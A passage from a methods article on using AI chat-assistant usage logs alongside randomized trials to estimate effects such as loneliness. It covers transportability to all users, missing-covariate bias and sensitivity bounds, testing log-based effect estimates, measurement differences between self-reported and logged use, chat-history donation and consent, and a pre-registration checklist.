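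Model updates matter least for predicting how developers work without AI. Chen and Stratton's records go back to January 2021, before GitHub released Copilot. Records from before Copilot can still help predict the control arm's outcomes if the tasks have stayed similar. New records of unassisted work will become scarcer as more developers refuse to work without an assistant.

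## From trial participants to all users

A company deciding whether to change its assistant, or a regulator deciding whether to restrict it, usually needs the average effect across all users. The calibration methods estimate effects for people like those in the trial, who may not be typical users. For example, the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues left out light users of ChatGPT.

To extend a trial's results to all users, an analyst takes the effects from the trial and a description of the users from the logs. The logs need to record the right covariates but not the outcomes, so the company would not have to survey anyone about loneliness for this step.

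### Reweighting and modelling

Suppose a trial finds that an assistant raises loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations among people under 26 and by 0.05 among older people. People under 26 make up 20% of the trial but 50% of users. The average effect in the trial is 0.08. If the effect depends only on age, the average among all users is 0.125.

An analyst can calculate the second figure by reweighting. Each young participant counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each older one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the trial the same age mix as the logs. The alternative is modelling, in which the analyst fits an outcome regression in each arm of the trial, predicts both outcomes for every logged user, and averages the differences. Both rest on the same identity:

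$$\tau_{\text{users}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{users}}\left[\tau(Z)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}\left[w(Z)\,\tau(Z)\right]$$

Here w(Z) is how common a value of Z is among users, divided by how common it is in the trial. Larger logs hardly make the result more precise, because the effects are still estimated from the trial. In the example, unequal weights make a trial of 1,000 people only as precise as an unweighted trial of 640, raising the standard error from 0.063 to 0.079.

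In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting and modelling on a simulated experiment about AI help with code review. About 175 of 1,000 people joined the experiment, most of them inexperienced developers, who gained more from AI. A plain comparison of the arms therefore greatly overestimated the average effect for the whole population. Both methods came close to that effect on average over 50 repetitions, but the reweighted estimates varied much more. Reweighting is unstable when a few participants, here the experienced developers, get very large weights. The modelling estimator did well even though it fitted straight lines to a curved effect, but this might not work with a different curve.

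Both approaches require that every kind of user had some chance of being in the trial. If nobody under 18 took part, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and a model can only extrapolate from adults. The logs must also represent all users, and they may not if they exclude people who opted out or did not log in.

The hardest condition to meet is that people with the same shared covariates respond to the assistant in the same way, on average, inside and outside the trial. This can fail because of an unrecorded characteristic, or because the treatment itself differs, for example if the company has updated the model since the trial. It can also fail because of other people's use. If assistants replace small requests for help between friends, someone whose friends all have an assistant may lose more contact than a trial participant whose friends do not.

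### The bias from a missing covariate

A missing covariate causes bias only if it changes the effect and its distribution differs between the trial and the user base. *Causal effect on a target population* gives a formula for this bias when effects are linear in the covariates. Suppose the effect depends on a shared covariate Z, such as age, and on a covariate U that the logs lack, such as distress before the trial:

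$$\tau(Z,U) = \alpha + \beta Z + \gamma U$$

The true average effect among users is α + β·E_users[Z] + γ·E_users[U]. An analyst without U in the logs can estimate only how the effect varies with Z in the trial. If U rises by c on average for each unit of Z, that is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}[\tau \mid Z] = \alpha + \beta Z + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}[U] + c\,(Z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}[Z])\right)$$

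Averaging this over the users' values of Z and subtracting the true effect gives

$$\text{bias} = -\gamma\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{users}}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}[U]\right) - c\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{users}}[Z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}[Z]\right)\right]$$

The bias is therefore −γ times the part of the missing covariate's shift that the shift in Z does not account for, where γ is the strength of the missing covariate. The formula applies to reweighting as well as modelling, and to any number of covariates if they are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations in both sources.

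Suppose very distressed people rarely volunteer for trials, so the average user is 0.5 standard deviations more distressed than the average participant. The effect on loneliness rises by 0.10 for each standard deviation of distress. Among both users and participants, people under 26 are 0.5 standard deviations more distressed than older people. The share of young people is 30 percentage points higher among users, which explains 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the difference in distress and leaves 0.35 unexplained. An estimate that adjusts only for age therefore has a bias of −0.10 × 0.35 = −0.035.

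| | Under 26 | 26 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the trial | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Effect among users, estimated from age | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| True effect among users | 0.235 | 0.085 | 0.16 |

Adjusting for age corrects a little over half of the difference between the trial and the user base. The estimates for both age groups are too low by the same amount, so the difference between the groups, 0.15, is correct. It would be wrong if only the volunteers aged 26 and over were calmer than other users their age.

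The Tennessee class-size experiment shows how large the bias can be. *Causal effect on a target population* takes the estimate from the full experiment, a gain of 12.8 points from small classes, as the truth. The researchers then drew a trial of 563 pupils, in which a pupil's chance of selection depended on the type of neighbourhood around the school. The estimated effect in this trial was only 4.9 points. A model with all the covariates raised the estimate to 13.1, but leaving out the neighbourhood variable raised it only to 5.9. Even with every covariate, the corrected estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 22.1.

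### Why imputing the covariate does not help

An analyst could estimate the relation between age and distress in the trial and use it to impute distress for every logged user. The average imputed value would be 0.15, because the imputation accounts only for users being younger. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.10, which produce the effects in the table, the estimate would be 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.125, the same as when distress is left out.

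The same happens if the logs record the covariate and the trial does not. Participants' imputed values depend only on the covariates recorded in both datasets, so they do not reflect that participants are less distressed than users of the same age. *Causal effect on a target population* proves that linear imputation leaves the bias unchanged in both cases, even if the analyst knows the true imputation model.

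Imputing distress would give the right answer if people of the same age were equally distressed in both sources. But then the shift in age would explain the entire shift in distress, and leaving out distress would cause no bias either.

If the target is the trial population, both shifts in the formula are zero, so the bias is also zero. MR-OSCAR can therefore use imputed covariates to predict outcomes without changing what it estimates.

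### Choosing a sufficient set of covariates

The two sources do not have to share every covariate. In *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, Egami and Hartman (2019) look for a separating set, which is a set of covariates that, when held fixed, make the size of the effect unrelated to whether a person is in the experiment. All the covariates that determine who takes part form such a set, and so do all those that change the effect, but a smaller set may be enough.

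One study examined a programme in Uganda that gave groups of young adults grants for training and starting businesses. The experiment recorded about 40 covariates, but the survey of the wider population included only eight of them. The study's algorithm requires the experiment to have recorded every variable that determined participation. It then searches for covariates recorded in both datasets that, when held fixed, make those variables unrelated to the outcomes in the experiment.

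In a loneliness trial, this search could easily fail. If people who live alone were more likely to volunteer, the shared covariates would have to explain why they are lonelier, and age and daily use probably cannot. The condition is also stricter than necessary. If living alone raises loneliness equally in both arms, it does not bias the estimated effect, but the covariates would still fail the check.

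Adjusting for more covariates than necessary reduces precision. In Uganda, the estimated effect on hours of employment was 5.1 among participants, with a standard error of 1.2. Reweighting on all eight covariates gave an estimate of 5.9 for the wider population and raised the standard error to 3.3, an increase equivalent to losing about six sevenths of the participants.

### How strong a missing covariate would have to be

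Without a sufficient set of covariates, an analyst can calculate how the answer would change under different assumptions about the missing one. If the trial recorded that covariate, the analyst can estimate from the trial how strongly it modifies the effect, and only its average among users is unknown. In the example, if users' average distress were between 0.2 and 0.8, the effect among them would be between 0.13 and 0.19.

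If the trial did not record the covariate, both its strength and its shift are unknown. A sensitivity map plots one against the other, with a line through the combinations that would change the conclusion. *Causal effect on a target population* suggests estimating the strength by imputing the covariate in the trial. However, this can attribute an effect of age to the missing covariate, as in the earlier example of emotional conversations.

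The paper applies such maps to CRASH-3, a trial of a drug for brain injury, to predict the drug's effect on disability among French patients. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the French data did not record how soon patients would get the drug, and the effect depends heavily on this timing. The drug could have a clear benefit if French patients were treated 10 to 30 minutes earlier than those in the trial, but it could cause harm if they were treated later.

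Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, express strength and shift as shares of variance, so that analysts can compare a missing covariate with recorded ones:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma_\tau \sqrt{\frac{R^2_\tau\, R^2_S}{\text{Var}(S)\,(1 - R^2_{S,Z})}}$$

S is 1 for trial participants and 0 for users in the comparison sample, and R²_{S,Z} is the share of the variance in S that the shared covariates explain. σ_τ is the standard deviation of individual effects among people with the same shared covariates. The missing covariate would explain a share R²_τ of the remaining variation in effects and a share R²_S of the remaining variation in S.

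In the age example, if σ_τ is 0.3 and the two samples are equally large, a missing covariate could reduce the estimate of 0.125 to zero only if the product of R²_τ and R²_S were at least 0.039. This would happen, for instance, if the covariate explained 20% of the variation in effects and 20% of the variation in S. Age explains about 4% and 10% respectively, a product of 0.004, so the missing covariate's product would have to be about ten times as large as age's.

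That comparison offers limited reassurance because age may be one of the weaker influences on how people respond, and covariates missing from the logs, such as living alone, could be much stronger. The bound also assumes that the missing covariate has the same strength and remaining shift for everyone. When Asiaee and colleagues simulated a strength that varied between people, intervals based on a constant limit did not reach 95% coverage, even when that limit was twice the strength used in their main simulation. They leave sensitivity analyses for subgroup effects to future work.

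In *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, the analysts instead specify the bias directly.

This 2026 paper extends a trial's results to two groups of patients in health records. It allows the effect in these groups to differ from the effect in the trial by an amount that depends on a propensity score. The estimated benefit was moderately sensitive to the analysts' assumptions about this difference.

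In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) assume that, among people with the same covariates in the same arm, each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among users as in the trial. With this assumption, they do not have to model the missing covariate. To find the highest possible average, they weight the highest outcomes by Λ and the rest by 1/Λ, choosing the cut-off so that the probabilities add up to 1. The upper limit for the effect is the highest average with the assistant minus the lowest average without it.

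For small effects, these bounds include zero even when Λ is close to 1. If loneliness is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same covariates, the bounds for an effect of 0.125 include zero once Λ reaches about 1.08. This is because the worst case shifts the two arms in opposite directions. If users are lonelier than participants by the same amount in both arms, the effect does not change, but the bounds also have to allow for opposite shifts, which are less likely.

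A larger trial does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Asiaee and colleagues where a covariate was missing, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell from about 50% with 200 participants to under 10% with 5,000, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value.

### Testing a log-based effect function against a trial

If the logs contain outcomes and cover both conditions, an analyst can estimate effects for all users directly from them and use the trial to check the estimates. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) proposes a formal test, called CAFE, for this check.

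1. The analyst estimates an effect function from the logs, which predicts the effect for any set of covariates.
2. The analyst divides the trial participants into K groups by characteristics they had before assignment, such as the predicted effect.
3. In each group, the analyst subtracts the average predicted effect from the difference in means between the arms, and divides the result by its standard error.
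4. The sum of the squared results is the test statistic:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\hat\tau_{\text{trial},k} - \bar\tau_{\text{logs},k}}{\hat\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If the effect function is right, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, so a large value is evidence against the function. Another version, CAFE-M, uses only the largest discrepancy, which makes it better at detecting an error confined to one group. If the analyst has already used the trial to calibrate the function, the test needs data from participants not used in the calibration.

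A function may not fit the trial because the logs are confounded or because the model is poor. To distinguish these causes, Cui and Yang also compare the function with the differences between treated and untreated people in held-out logs. If the function fits the logs but not the trial, that suggests confounding. If it fits neither, the model is poor, and the logs may be confounded as well.

The researchers tried the test on the Tennessee data, using a tenth of the pupils as the trial and the rest as unconfounded observational data. Effect functions from ridge regression and a causal forest usually passed, with average p-values of about 0.3 for ridge regression and 0.4 to 0.5 for the causal forest, but those from ordinary linear regression clearly failed. When they introduced hidden confounding, the average p-values for ridge regression and the causal forest fell to 0.03 or less.

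When effects are as small as those on loneliness, passing the test is weak evidence that the log-based estimates are accurate. If a trial of 1,000 people has four equal groups and the log-based effect is 0.10 too high in each, the test detects the error only about one time in five.

Passing the test, even in a very large trial, would not rule out modifiers that the function omits. A function based on age could match the trial in both age groups even if the effect varies strongly with distress within each group. Cui and Yang warn against treating a pass as evidence that covariates found only in the trial do not change the effect. Grouping participants by a covariate that the function omits can make the test more powerful, but only if the trial recorded that covariate. If the function uses covariates that only the logs record, the analyst must impute them for the participants, and the result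 then depends on the imputation.

The test can also favour the wrong function for users at large. In the distress example, a function that predicts 0.20 for young people and 0.05 for older ones matches the trial exactly but is 0.035 too low for users in both groups. The correct function for users, which predicts 0.235 and 0.085, would fail the test in a large enough trial, and the second comparison would wrongly indicate that confounding was the cause.

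## What the cases have in common, and how to record data that can be joined

In every case so far, the same few properties determine whether logs can make a trial more precise. The table compares the cases where the logs or records came from outside the trial. The last column gives the gain over analysing the trial alone.

| Case | Same outcome in both sources | Both arms in the logs | Shared covariates | Fixed before treatment | Target population | Precision gained |
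|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Yes | Not needed | Strong: earlier assignments | Yes | Students in the tests | Usually like adding less than 20% more students |
| Obesity trial | Yes | Control only | Moderate: starting weight, demographics | Probably | Children in the trial | Intervals 0% to 19% narrower |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Only in district records | No | Strong in district records | District records yes, platform logs no | Students in remedial sessions | Not tried, probably small |
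| Gemini in Sierra Leone | No | No | None so far | No | Students in the trial's classes | None possible yet |
| ChatGPT voice trial | No | Rough match only | Weak: age | No, because accounts were new | People who completed the trial | None possible |
| Giving up AI | Only if the company surveys users | Continued use only | Account age, earlier use | Yes | Daily ChatGPT users in the US | Not tried, at most 29% |
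| Copilot at Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Strong: earlier output, hire date | Mostly | The company's developers | Not tried, probably small |
| METR's 2025 trial | No | Yes | Moderate: earlier code changes | Yes | Experienced open-source developers | Not tried |

In the two cases with a measured gain, somebody already recorded the outcome for practical reasons. ASSISTments has to record whether a student has finished an assignment, and doctors weigh children. Companies that run assistants have no such reason to measure their users' loneliness.

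### Which mismatches waste data and which change the answer

The next table sorts the mismatches by their consequences, and by whether a larger trial would make them less serious.

| Mismatch | Consequence | Does a larger trial help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared covariates predict V poorly | Less precision | Yes |
| Outcomes differ between logs and trial in a simple way | Less precision | Yes |
| The analysis starts from the logs' effect, and confounding differs between subgroups | Part of the confounding stays in the estimate | Yes, but slowly |
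| Use after assignment defines the subgroups | The arms contain different kinds of people | No |
| Imputed V defines the subgroups | The estimate attributes effects of Z to V | No |
| The target is all users, and a covariate that changes the effect is missing | The average is wrong | No |
| The logs lack the outcome | The analyst cannot fit an outcome model | No |

Asiaee and colleagues distinguish confounding from effect modification when estimating the average effect across all users. People who have just been through a break-up may chat more and also feel lonelier, which would confound a comparison of users and non-users in the logs. A break-up can bias an average extended from the trial to all users only if it also changes how people respond to an assistant, as distress did in the earlier example.

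The treatment can change what people talk about as well as how much they talk, so it is also unsafe to define subgroups by what people discuss during a trial. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) labelled 95,405 messages from a trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot for three weeks. Users asked for a judgement or decision on a personal matter in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% of messages to the challenging one and 4.4% of messages to the balanced one.

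### One name for two measurements

The two sources may also measure the same covariate differently, which is easy to overlook when it has the same name in both. For example, trial participants may report how many minutes a day they use an assistant, while the company's server counts the minutes, and both datasets have a column called "daily use". *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) lists consistent measurement among the assumptions needed to extend a trial's results, meaning that covariates are measured in the same way and without error in the trial and the target population.

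Self-reported use agrees too weakly with logged use to replace it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons covering 52,007 people, mostly about phones and social media. The average correlation was 0.38 (interval 0.33 to 0.42), so self-reports explained about 14% of the variation in logged use. In only 3 of 49 comparisons was the average self-report within 5% of the logged average. The other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so no standard correction factor would work.

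There is less evidence on AI assistants, but it is similar. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people which of eight roles they most often gave ChatGPT or Claude, such as making a decision for them or laying out options. Only 12 named the role that a classifier found most often in their chat histories. Some may have interpreted the roles differently from the definitions the classifier used, although 92% agreed afterwards that its report described their use accurately.

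Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated histories. The amount of use was similar, with about 2.5 more sessions a week in the survey, but paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey than in the logs. The similar amounts of use do not show that individuals reported theirs accurately, because Voncken did not link answers to histories and the averages could match even if nobody's answer matched their own log.

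Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe such differences with a simple model. If X is the more precise measurement and W the other one, then

$$W = \psi + \theta X + \varepsilon$$

With ψ = 0 and θ = 1, the error is random. Other values make it systematic, for example if heavy users understate their use by a larger proportion. The error is differential if ψ, θ or the spread of ε depends on the outcome. In simulations, Luijken and colleagues found that when a model was fitted with one measurement and applied to the other, its predictions were miscalibrated, sometimes so badly that the model was no longer useful.

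When a model fitted to logged use supplies a baseline prediction, putting self-reported use into it mainly makes the estimate less precise, because the trial can correct the slope. Suppose self-reported use, W, and logged use both have variance 1 and a correlation of r, their errors are random apart from scale, and loneliness rises by β for each unit of logged use. The best prediction from self-reported use is βrW. An analyst who puts W into the log model gets βW instead, which adds a mean squared error of β²(1 − r)². Leaving use out of the model adds β²r², so inserting the self-report is worse than ignoring use whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.38, inserting the self-report adds 0.38β² and leaving use out adds 0.14β².

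Subgroup comparisons are more sensitive to errors in self-reported use. If self-reported and logged use are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.38, only 42% of the people in the top quarter by self-report are also in the top quarter by logged use, compared with 19% of everyone else. If an assistant raises loneliness by 0.30 standard deviations more among people in the top quarter by logged use than among others, a comparison based on self-reports would show a difference of only 0.30 × (0.42 − 0.19), or 0.07. A trial would need almost 20 times as many participants to detect this difference as it would if it grouped people by logged use.

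When the target is all users, even an error that is the same for everyone causes bias. Suppose trial participants and ordinary users both spend 30 minutes a day with the assistant, but participants report 45. In the trial, the effect averages 0.10 and rises by 0.004 for each reported minute. An analyst who compares ordinary users' logged 30 minutes with participants' reported 45 would conclude that ordinary users use the assistant less, and would estimate an effect of 0.04 for them. The correct estimate is 0.10, because the two groups are identical.

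The error in self-reported use may also depend on the outcome. *The role of depression in the discrepancy* found that, among 325 iPhone users, depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with logged use, and more with overestimating than with underestimating. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* found that, among 495 adolescents, internalising symptoms such as anxiety and low mood were associated with self-reported social media use over the past year but not with tracked use. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier work that links larger errors to loneliness. In a loneliness trial, the self-reported "heavy users" may therefore include many lonely people who use the assistant no more than anyone else.

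If researchers have both self-reported and logged use for some of the same people, they can estimate how the two measures relate instead of assuming that they are equal. Otherwise, it is safer to treat them as different covariates, with self-reported use available only in the trial and logged use only in the logs.

### What better data would add

Better data can improve an estimate more than a better model can. In the earlier example, 100 of the trial's 1,000 participants lived alone, and the residual variance in this subgroup was 0.60 after adjusting for the trial's own covariates. Calibrated logs reduced it to 0.55, of which 0.50 was noise that no prediction from those covariates could remove. If participants' real conversation histories explained a tenth of that noise, it would fall to 0.45.

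| Approach | Standard error | 95% margin | Equivalent subgroup size, trial alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0.155 | ±0.30 | 100 |
| Calibrated logs, with V left out or imputed | 0.148 | ±0.29 | 109 |
| Own logs linked for 55% of participants | 0.145 | ±0.28 | 115 |
| Own logs linked for everyone | 0.141 | ±0.28 | 120 |
| 100 more people who live alone | 0.110 | ±0.21 | 200 |
| 500 people who live alone | 0.069 | ±0.14 | 500 |

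### Linking participants' own logs

Linking improves the precision of this estimate only a little, but it makes V a shared covariate. The trial can then estimate how the effect depends on what people talk about, which imputation cannot do however many people take part. If 550 of the 1,000 participants link their histories, and 30% of those 550 mostly have emotional conversations, the estimated difference in effect between that group and the rest of the 550 has a margin of ±0.28. If all 1,000 link their histories, the margin is ±0.21.

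Researchers should ask for the histories before assignment, so that both arms contain the same kinds of donors on average and the comparison between them remains valid. If they ask afterwards, the treatment may influence who agrees. They should also use only conversations from before the trial. In the ChatGPT voice trial, the researchers would have had to ask participants for their old histories before giving them new accounts.

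Many people decline to donate their data. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed a study and donated their ChatGPT history. The researchers contacted these 767 again to link their histories to records of their work on Prolific, and received histories from 425 (55%). Cheng and colleagues invited 139 eligible people to donate, and 52 (37%) completed the study.

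People who agree to share their logs also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, to donate their chat logs. People were more likely to donate if they had used the service longer, disclosed more to it or were single, and less likely if they interacted more intensely or had higher well-being. The study corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and uses it to adjust the main analysis. In a trial, this selection would not bias the estimated effect among donors, but the effect among everyone else could differ.

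### What participants have to reveal

People can get their own chat histories even if the company does not cooperate with a study. ChatGPT has an export function, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) had participants in Europe request their data under the right of access in the EU's data protection law, then donate the files and answer a survey. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, along with the donors' age, gender and country. An automated process replaced names and places with generic markers.

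Removing names doesn't remove what people wrote about their health or relationships, so some researchers go further. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the histories of 36 students but collected no demographics and kept no record of which student supplied which history. This protects the students but prevents anyone from joining the histories to a test score or a questionnaire.

A trial rarely needs the text of participants' messages. *GPTFootprint* (2025) had participants upload their history to a temporary online notebook that counted their queries, and they reported only the totals. Cheng and colleagues' tool labelled each message and gave participants a file of labels, timestamps and totals, without the text. Participants could inspect the file before deciding whether to share it. For labelling, the tool sent the text to Google's Gemini through the researchers' server,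 which did not store it. A classifier that runs on the participant's own computer would avoid sending the text to anyone else.

A small program of this kind could also solve the measurement problem. If participants and the company each run it on their own data, with the same classifier, then "messages per week" and "share of emotional conversations" mean the same thing in both sources. The trial would receive a dozen numbers per person, and fitting a model would not require the company to release other users' individual records.

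Consent forms should describe the link between participants' answers and their chat histories. The form for the follow-up in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* mentioned a coded identifier that might connect answers to "prior research records", but it did not name the chat histories. The university's ethics board approved this. A trial that asks about loneliness should probably be more explicit, even if fewer people consent.

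### Asking logged users the trial's questions

A survey of logged users can supply the missing outcome. Phang and colleagues showed that this is technically possible by attaching the answers to their pop-up survey to internal user identifiers. How much precision the survey adds depends mainly on the number of covariates in the outcome model. Suppose the trial has 300 people per arm, the company surveys 4,000 users in each condition, and two coefficients per arm differ between the trial and the survey. By the approximations used earlier, the survey would narrow the intervals by about 1% for a linear model with 20 covariates and about 7% for one with 100.

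The survey is more valuable for extending the results to all users. Suppose the effect on loneliness is 0.30 larger among people who live alone, and the company knows only that between 10% and 40% of users do. This unknown share alone leaves the average effect among users uncertain over a range of 0.09. Asking 1,000 randomly chosen users whether they live alone would estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points and narrow that range to about 0.02, which imputation cannot do. People who answer may differ from those who ignore the survey, but the company has logs for both groups and can at least adjust for differences in use.

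The same question can produce different measurement errors in different settings. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) allows the error in an outcome to differ between studies and between the arms of a trial. If paid participants all understate their loneliness compared with people answering a pop-up, calibration to the trial can correct the difference. But if people who have given up AI report feeling less lonely because they expect to, the trial's estimate is biased, and logs cannot correct it.

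### Recruiting more people from the subgroup

Recruiting more participants is the simplest remedy and often the most effective. In the example, using logs to improve the baseline prediction increased precision as much as recruiting nine more participants who live alone. Recruiting ten would therefore give slightly more precision, with no assumptions about the logs.

A trial can also keep its total size and recruit more people from the smaller group. If 500 of the 1,000 participants live alone instead of 100, the standard error of the difference in effect between the two groups falls from 0.163 to 0.098. The standard error of the average effect rises from 0.049 to 0.063, because the analyst has to give people who live alone less weight to restore their true share of 10%. The researchers would have to screen about 5,000 people to enrol 500 who live alone. That is feasible, since Zhao and colleagues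 screened 7,900 people for their abstention trial.

Logs can reduce the screening needed to recruit a subgroup if they record the characteristic that defines it. For example, a company could invite users who have had many emotional conversations without asking thousands of others first.

### Randomising within the product

A company can run the trial inside its product. Suppose it invites 100,000 users to answer a first survey, and 5,000 do so, including 500 who live alone. The company can then randomise all 5,000 between two versions of its assistant. The participants' earlier logs are already linked, and the outcome, treatment and covariates all come from one system. The company still has to get answers to a final survey, and differences in dropout between the two arms could bias the result. The trial compares two versions of the assistant, so it does not show what would happen without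 an assistant.

A company can use the randomness in a chatbot's answers, as Athey and colleagues propose, by generating two answers to a query, showing the user only one, and storing the probability of each. This doubles the cost of running the model for the sampled queries, although the company can generate the second answer later. If the probabilities are not available, the company can generate several more answers and count how many have the feature of interest, such as a friendly tone. To do this, it must have saved the original query and context and still have access to the same model version.

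The method estimates the effect of friendly answers as the model produces them, so if friendly answers also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to make its assistant friendlier in the same way, but less useful to a psychologist interested in friendliness alone. The method also works better for outcomes that follow soon after an answer than for loneliness, which may depend on hundreds of answers.

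### Choosing whom to randomise next

If a trial enrols people in rounds, the logs can help to choose the next participants. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data*, score every candidate on three criteria:

- how much the predicted effect varies when the model makes the prediction repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off
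- how under-represented similar people are in the data collected so far
- how one-sided the treatment was among similar people in the logs, measured as 2|e − 0.5|, where e is the estimated probability of treatment

They rank the candidates on each criterion, add the ranks with chosen weights, and enrol those with the highest totals. They then assign the treatment at random, update the model and repeat. The choice of participants can depend on earlier results without biasing the comparison, because chance still decides each person's treatment after they are chosen. In the version that Gao and colleagues analyse mathematically, the logs determine where to experiment, and only randomised outcomes enter the effect estimate.

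The method was tested on a ride-hailing platform, where the treatment was a free upgrade and the outcome was whether the customer completed the order. For one of three models, 100,000 actively chosen orders gave about the same result as 500,000 randomly chosen ones. The test measured how well the model ranked orders by their response to the upgrade, not how accurately it estimated the effects.

A small loneliness trial would probably gain less from choosing its participants carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that, with d distinct segments of users and B participants, no way of choosing participants can in general make the error shrink faster than √(d/B). With ten equal segments and 1,000 participants, each segment has 100 people and an unadjusted standard error of 0.20. Halving this error in every segment takes about four times as many participants, however large the logs are. Choosing participants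 well is useful mainly when some segments matter more than others or when a random sample would leave some almost empty. It also takes time, because each round of a four-week trial has to finish before researchers can use its outcomes to choose participants for the next.

### A checklist for a pre-registered analysis

Before assigning anyone to a condition, the researchers should write down the following:

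1. Whether the target is the trial's participants or all users. If it is all users, list the covariates expected to change the effect and say where their distribution among users will come from.
2. Every subgroup, using only information from before assignment, with its expected size and margin of error from the trial alone.
3. The outcome's wording, scale and timing in each source.
4. How each source measures every shared covariate. Give self-reported and logged versions different names, and check their agreement in people who have both.
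5. When participants will be asked to link their logs, what they will share, and how the analysis will treat those who decline.
6. The dates and assistant versions that the logs will cover.
7. Whether the logs will supply only a baseline prediction or also an estimate of the effect. In the second case, state how large the comparative bias could be and report results for several values.
8. A trial-only analysis with the same covariates and the same final regression, and a rule for choosing between it and the analysis that uses logs. Report both.
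9. How the intervals will account for the selection of covariates, with a simulation of their coverage at the trial's actual size.
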